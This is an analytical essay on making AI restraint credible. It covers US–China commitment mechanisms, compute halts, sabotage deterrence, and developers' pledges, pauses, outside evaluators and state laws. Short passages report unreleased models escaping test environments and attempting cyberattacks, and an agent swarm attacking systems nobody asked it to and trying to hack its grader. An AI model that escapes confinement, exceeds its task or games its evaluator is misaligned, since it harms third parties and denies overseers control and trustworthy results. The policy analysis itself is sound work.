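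Some modest steps would make a broken promise more awkward. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a larger say in the use of force, but new limits on the president would need careful drafting. Government lawyers have argued that the existing limits did not cover the air strikes on Libya in 2011 or Syria in 2018. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a "significant armed conflict" defined one as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

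Such steps can also backfire. If the United States suddenly tightened its rules for secret AI weapons programmes, a rival might conclude that the US would soon have such weapons.

### Making trampling impossible

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone. It is the closest equivalent in AI policy to burning the bridge. The United States could ensure that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that they refused to use those abilities even on their operator's orders. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would have no reason to attack.

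Developers don't know how to build systems that reliably refuse. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) describes recent incidents in which unreleased models broke out of closed test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Companies that can't confine their systems can hardly guarantee what those systems will refuse to do. Removing the abilities is no easier, since they tend to appear as models improve in general.

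To check the guarantee, the rival would also have to confirm that the American systems it knew about could not or would not trample the rival, and that there were no others. Inspecting a system closely might reveal how to build one, which the United States would want to keep secret. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the country. American satellites could identify the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk by its size and position. They could also spot a large data centre, but not see what its chips are computing.

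Even a perfect guarantee about AI systems might not cover what they invent. A system that never designed a weapon could still make scientific discoveries that the armed forces used to build one. To prevent this, the United States might have to keep its AI systems out of much useful research.

AI systems also help build their successors, so each would have to refuse to work on a new system that lacked the guarantee, and the commitment would have to survive many generations. Safety researchers, however, generally want to be able to correct a system's goals when those goals turn out to be wrong. Patell and Guest acknowledge this conflict and warn that the same technique could entrench bad principles as firmly as good ones.

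### Chips abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also sketch some more speculative mechanisms, including an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. With an ordinary deposit, an aggressive state could wait until it had its money back and then attack. They suggest that the United States instead house a significant number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely. It would never need to take the chips back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled on other countries.

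The deposit has to be large enough to deter an aggressive government and small enough for American politicians to accept, and there may be no amount that meets both conditions. A powerful United States might also take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at once.

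But the host must also be willing to act. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could persuade the third person to cancel the buyer's bet, and the United States would have stronger ways to persuade the host. A small country that had just watched the United States trample a great power would have strong reason to leave the chips alone. Losing the chips would also come too late if AI had already designed the weapons. Still, chip escrow needs less new technology than the other mechanisms, and it could raise the penalty for trampling without making it impossible.

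In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that work only for defence. In Patell and Guest's version, a lock would keep each weapon from firing until an enemy had attacked. Such weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal. Rivals would need to check that nobody had removed the locks or was building replacements without them.

Each weapon would also have to detect on its own whether an attack had taken place. Its owner might try to fake an attack to make it fire, and an enemy might try to conceal a real one. When the two sides negotiated the test for an attack, each would prefer one that it secretly knew how to cheat. A lock that disabled a missile inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect the missile's location. But the missile couldn't retaliate against that rival unless somebody could release the lock after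 an attack, and the two sides would again have to agree on what counted as one.

The last mechanism is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected an American first strike, a device might cut the power to important military data centres or lock other assets. Patell and Guest compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach, after which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. Unlike sanctions, a power cut would not depend on anyone's cooperation to take effect.

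A device that shuts down American data centres if the United States strikes first would depend on its sensors. An enemy could fake the evidence of an American first strike, wait for the data centres to shut down and then attack. An override would protect against this, but a government set on conquest could use it too. Such a government could also build new systems that the device didn't control.

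Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these mechanisms today, and not at all obvious that it should. They also worry that a country known to be able to bind itself would attract demands for other commitments, as happens to one player in Schelling's linked games. Overall, they judge that restraint would be hard to make credible to a rival sure of both American dominance and American aggression, but could well be enough for a rival that doubted either.

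### A halt that binds everyone

Patell and Guest leave the United States free to win the race. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, want to stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations to train.

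The coalition would enforce the limits through the supply of AI chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. It would locate existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to watch how owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and about two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Verification therefore depends on finding almost all the chips, because a hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million, could reach the ban threshold in a week if their owner linked them efficiently.

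Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the limits, so the coalition would also ban some AI research. This ban seems harder to enforce, because the research needs much less equipment than a large training run.

Scher and colleagues describe developers who fear a catastrophe but race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem. That suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but their own view of the danger implies a different game. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of arms control, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to everyone.

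| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 1.6 | −1.1 |

With these payoffs, the situation becomes an assurance game if the risk of catastrophe is above about 4 per cent. Verification is then easier, because it only has to reassure governments that already want to hold back. If the risk is 10 per cent, a government should hold back when it is more than about 39 per cent sure that the other will.

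But each government has to believe in the danger and believe that the other does too. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent is still in a prisoner's dilemma and has a reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

They also reject a halt by one country. They estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt that nobody else joined might gain a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and could impose sanctions on those that stayed out.

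The agreement closes fewer options than the talk of a ban suggests, because its members would keep today's AI systems and nearly all of their chips. Each could therefore resume training if another cheated, which makes cheating unattractive, as in the repeated arms race. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement has drawbacks: the world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does.

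### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology founder Alexandr Wang rely on the threat of the preventive attack that Patell and Guest want to avert. They argue that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and argue that it already describes relations between the great powers. They would strengthen it by making clear in advance how an attacker might escalate and by placing data centres far from cities.

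Deterrence by threat of sabotage assumes that each state would exploit a lead if it had one, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and it removes almost none of their options. Each state keeps the means to attack and, like the parties to the ABM Treaty, leaves itself open to attack. The threat needs no special commitment if a state would rather sabotage its rival than let the rival exploit a lead.

A state may often prefer sabotage. Suppose the attacker loses 5 by sabotaging a project, far less than it would lose in a war, and stops the project half the time. If being trampled means a loss of 100, as before, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance that the project would lead to trampling is above 10 per cent. The small loss makes the threat believable, but a state that acts on an 11 per cent chance will usually be attacking a project that would not have harmed it. If the developer spreads its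 chips over many protected sites, so that sabotage works only one time in ten, the chance has to be above 50 per cent, and the threat becomes much weaker.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and rivals may not notice when a project reaches it. This is a serious weakness because the sabotage has to come before the developer is strong enough to prevent it, a problem Fearon's gunslingers also face.

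Researchers also disagree about whether states would attack at all. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of that debate and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other. Burdette and colleagues argue in a 2025 article that AI probably won't cause the next big war. If Burdette is right, the threat of sabotage will deter few developers, but American promises of restraint are also less necessary.

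Promising restraint is hard to combine with deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. A believable American promise not to dominate other states would give rivals less reason to sabotage American projects, which would weaken the threat meant to discourage those projects. In a later defence of deterrence, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

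### Pressure through trade

Goldstein and Salib propose a milder threat. They support pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, but argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

This fits a prisoner's dilemma in which one side can change the other's payoffs. With the usual numbers, China gets 3 if both countries hold back and 4 if it races alone. If throttling would reduce its payoff from racing by more than 1, China does better by holding back. But a deal that kept China behind permanently might be worth less to it than the 1 it gets when both race, and the threat would then have to be larger. The United States therefore needs less pressure when the terms are more equal.

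Threatening to throttle trade doesn't close any of the United States' options in advance, so the threat's credibility depends on what the United States would want to do after China cheated. Throttling trade would hurt American firms and consumers too, and the American government might prefer to resume the AI race. China might also retaliate with its own trade restrictions.

The threat also needs a promise to allow trade if China complies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States has so far kept its main restriction, export controls on advanced AI chips, out of the talks on AI risk. The United States tightened the controls again just before the two presidents met in November. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does about pacing, they give it no reason to slow down.

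### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI risk, but they have announced no limits on development. At trade talks with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussions there as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 for separate talks on AI.

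President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese text kept the term AI and put the exchange "in" November.

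A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could make restraint more stable, even though it closes no options. If a government learns quickly that an escaped AI system caused a cyberattack, it is less likely to mistake the attack for a deliberate one and abandon its own restraint in response. But the country where the incident happens decides whether to report it, and that country has a reason to hide an embarrassing failure.

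*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), listed possible subjects for the November talks: what counts as a serious risk, which incidents a government must report and how soon, and what happens if it fails to report one. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would bring the channel closer to a commitment. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

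The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had urged the governments to go further and discuss pacing itself. Bessent's stated aims for November were narrower. According to ifeng's Chinese news report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he hopes for a channel for warnings and an exchange of standards for testing large models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. Their public positions still differed, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

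The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If kept strictly, the new agreement would rule out fully automatic retaliation, but it would be very hard to verify because an outsider can't tell from a weapon whether its software waits for a person's approval.

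It is unclear whether the Shenzhen discussions counted as the promised dialogue or the two governments planned a separate session. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in Caixin on 24 November 2026, still described the next dialogue as due that month. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

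## Pledges and pauses by AI developers

AI companies can slow down without a treaty, and several have promised to do so in certain circumstances. Whether such a promise affects a rival depends on which actions it makes impossible or damaging for the company, who can check that the company is keeping it, and who can cancel it.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest pledges by an AI developer. The company feared a race in which nobody would have time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding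 within two years.

OpenAI's charter promises that it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If rivals had believed this promise, the leading developer could have taken its time over safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise. OpenAI has continued to compete with the other leading developers.

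Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more precise. It sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This gave employees and outsiders a definite commitment to check, although Anthropic tested the models itself. The company's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The policy also allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe.

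The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of the next level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the security requirement for that level just days earlier, so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the model's weights. A company can still relax a rule it wrote for itself shortly before the rule would constrain it.

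### Clauses that release a company when a rival moves first

By 2025 three leading developers had published safety frameworks that let them do less if others did less.

| Framework | When the company may lower its safeguards | What else the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
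| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI would confirm that the risk had changed, announce its decision, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google presents some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry |

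In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and to publish regular reports on risk.

Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, told the magazine that he understood the change but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single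 moment that set off an alarm.

A clause that frees a company from its pledge when a rival cheats can deter cheating, as the threat to resume racing does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has cheated, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that one has. Having more developers makes this problem worse, because the least careful one can release all the others from their pledges. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance in any year of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will do so is 41 per cent.

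Anthropic also argued in its 2024 policy that if a rival had already created the danger, its own contribution would be small. Whether this is true depends on the danger. A second unsafe system adds little if the fear is that a system will explain how to make a weapon, because anyone who wants the instructions can get them from the first. But if the fear is that a system will escape its developer's control, each system may be a separate danger. If each then has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two have a 19 per cent chance between them, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. OpenAI's condition that it must not meaningfully add to the risk would therefore, on an honest reading, permit weaker safeguards only in the weapons case.

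Anthropic still makes a looser promise to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because the promise depends on the company's own belief, outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it.

### Asking for the means to slow down

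In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 listed signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

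The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They lack the tools to commit to a slowdown, mainly ways to check what other developers are doing. Without them, a company willing to slow down only if its rivals did could not tell whether they had.

The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have some power to slow their companies. Signing had little downside for them and committed them to nothing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing, writing that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, but a signature is weak evidence of what any company would do, for the reason Aumann gave about promises of restraint. Asking for inspection tools is somewhat better evidence than promising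 restraint, because working tools would expose a cheat. Schulman also wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

Anthropic had already said in June that it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes researchers who doubted the premise, including Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

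### The calls of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

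He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now he believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

Amodei proposed three steps that need progressively wider agreement:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
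2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. That step makes promises about speed easier to check, but it does not slow anything down, and Anthropic had not yet made such promises. The company could probably risk going first because a rival that refused to follow would gain little time.

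*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei has long argued that one company's good practices spread to others in this way. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

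Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals match Anthropic's standards but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so a competition to match them does not reassure him. Altman's reply is evidence that rivals will copy a measure that requires little sacrifice, but not that they would copy one that requires a large sacrifice.

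Other critics focused on Anthropic's own interest in the proposal. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said it would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay lends some support to this objection by presenting coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. A leading company benefits from a rule that slows everyone equally, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rule but does not make a slowdown a bad idea.

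Nobody has agreed on what pacing means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a certain level of capability. Amodei defines it as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm this. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) lists other possibilities, such as limits on how companies divide their computing power between serving customers and building new systems. Until developers settle on a standard, a company can speed up without breaking any promise.

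Leicht adds that they would then need a way to check compliance and a government willing to hold defectors to the standard. He thinks the world would face almost as much risk as before if even one major developer refused. As of mid-September, President Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings fearmongering. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models.

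### What evaluators can see and what they can publish

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within a week. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

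Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may find it hard to stay independent while it builds a billion-dollar business alongside the company it evaluates. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the METR arrangement also raises questions about independence and transparency.

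On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters to anyone who wants to pace that research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removals and describes what kinds of evidence are missing, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed.

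A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down therefore has to rely on what METR reports. The evidence that would convince the rival might also help it catch up, and states would face the same difficulty in inspecting each other's AI systems. METR has some credibility because it has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In October it reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risk from Anthropic's models and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", even though it tentatively agreed that the risk was low.

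*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but Anthropic controls the building and the computer systems, so it could still end the access. If it did, everyone would know, and it would have to explain why. The damage to its reputation would resemble the audience cost of backing down from a public threat, which is real but often too small to prevent backing down.

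### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main American AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions protections against AI systems accessing places they should not.

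Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, and told reporters that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Competitors have a strong motive to catch each other breaking the accord, but they can't see inside each other's laboratories. Auditors have that access, but under the accord their reports go to the directors of the company they audited.

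The accord may still matter as a basis for future law. Its text leaves open the possibility that the government might eventually turn the steps into laws and regulations, and a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to fight a law that requires one. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now.

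### Whether anything has slowed down

Some developers have announced delays. In August, before the September calls, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

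Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Anthropic can't recover that time, but the delay leaves it free to hurry with the model after this one. Better security for its weights is also in its commercial interest. Outsiders learned of the delay from Amodei and have no easy way to check when training would otherwise have begun.

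Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total eight weeks, during which its researchers could still use older models. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Unlike the delay, the waiting period is a rule about future conduct, and METR's staff might be able to see whether the company follows it. But Anthropic describes it as experimental and could drop it at any time.

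These pledges and pauses have not yet produced a visible gap between releases. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced a new version of the model whose development OpenAI had slowed in August. Anthropic's delay in pretraining would affect its releases only months later, so it is too early to say that it has had no effect. But nobody outside the companies can currently tell a slowdown from the usual uneven timing of product launches.

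### Laws, contracts and control of chips

A law can bind a company to its commitments more firmly than the company can bind itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids them to mislead the public about their compliance, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers. An Illinois law, SB 315, will add mandatory annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

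These laws penalize a company for breaking a published promise but let it choose what to promise. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore delete a pause clause before the clause applied. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer its law covers. Publicity and the evidence a violation would give to people suing the company probably deter more than the fine.

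State legislatures could repeal these laws, and Congress could override them. In November Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He has moved towards supporting firmer constraints. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that Anthropic and other safety advocates had first focused on measures to "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, because the risks were still unclear. He now wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. By November he had added speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These rules would remove options because Anthropic could not give itself permission to proceed.

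A company could also bind itself by contract. For example, it could have the owner of its data centres agree not to run any training job above a certain size. But as with the bet in Schelling's house sale, the company could later pay the owner to cancel the agreement, and the owner would normally be glad to sell more computing time. The contract would be harder to cancel if the other party lost something whenever the company raced, and the company's competitors have the most to lose.

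But an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output as among the worst. A joint slowdown can also harm safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing not to do so. A court might be more lenient with AI developers who delayed a product to make it safer, but few companies would want to test that in court. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Leicht warns that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating at all.

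Companies may lawfully ask the government together for a rule, and *Pacing the Frontier* is roughly such a request. If Congress set the limit, companies would not need a private agreement, and even a developer that refused to join would have to comply.

Control of computing power would be the most binding constraint, since a developer without enough chips cannot carry out a large training run, whatever its directors decide. Someone outside the company would have to hold that control and be willing to use it. Anthropic already rents much of its data centre capacity from Musk, who has a competing AI developer. He would readily enforce a limit on Anthropic, but he would have an incentive to enforce it too eagerly and none to apply it to his own company.

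A government would be a more natural choice, but its existing powers may not be enough. A reader argues in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that no American statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The president would probably have to rely on a law for economic emergencies, which the Supreme Court has ruled does not allow peacetime tariffs, or on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce materials to national defence. According to the comment, nobody has used either law to limit how fast a technology develops.

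## Does coordination conflict with keeping options open?

Many people who want to slow AI development want time to learn more before anyone does something irreversible. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, asked for an option to buy time. But Schelling's devices make promises credible by taking options away, which suggests an argument that the two aims conflict:

1. Rivals can keep up mutual restraint only if each can credibly promise it.
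2. A promise of restraint is credible only if the party that makes it has closed its option to defect.
3. Closing options defeats the aim of keeping them open.

If all of this is true, states and companies have to choose between stable restraint and open options.

### Restraint without promises

In a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides need credible promises to hold back. In an assurance game, each side only has to be confident enough that the other will hold back, and about 39 per cent confidence was enough in the AI race with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government might get that confidence from what it knows of the other side's interests, without any promise. High costs can also help, as they did with American and Soviet missile defences.

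Patell and Guest note that real governments may believe another state's commitment even if keeping it would not be that state's best choice when the time comes. They also separate two reasons a rival may distrust a state. The rival may not know what the state wants, or it may expect the state to have a reason to break its word later. If the only problem is ignorance, good evidence of the state's aims solves it without the state having to change its incentives.

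So rivals can sometimes coordinate without binding promises. But rivals who would exploit each other's restraint are the ones who most need an agreement, and the argument still applies to them.

### Credible promises without closed options

A party may have no better choice than to keep its promise even though it has given up none of its options. Someone else may have made breaking the promise unattractive, or the party may never have wanted to break it.

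| What makes restraint credible | What a state can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The other side would retaliate | Nothing | Race, and face a rival that races too |
| A penalty for racing | Race without paying | Race when it gains more than the penalty |
| Inspection | Race in secret | Race openly |
| A shared interest in restraint | Nothing | Race, though it doesn't want to |
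| Destruction of the means to race | Race, until it rebuilds them | Everything else |

Coordination can depend on keeping options open. Retaliation is the clearest example, because restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lasts only while each side can still race if the other does.

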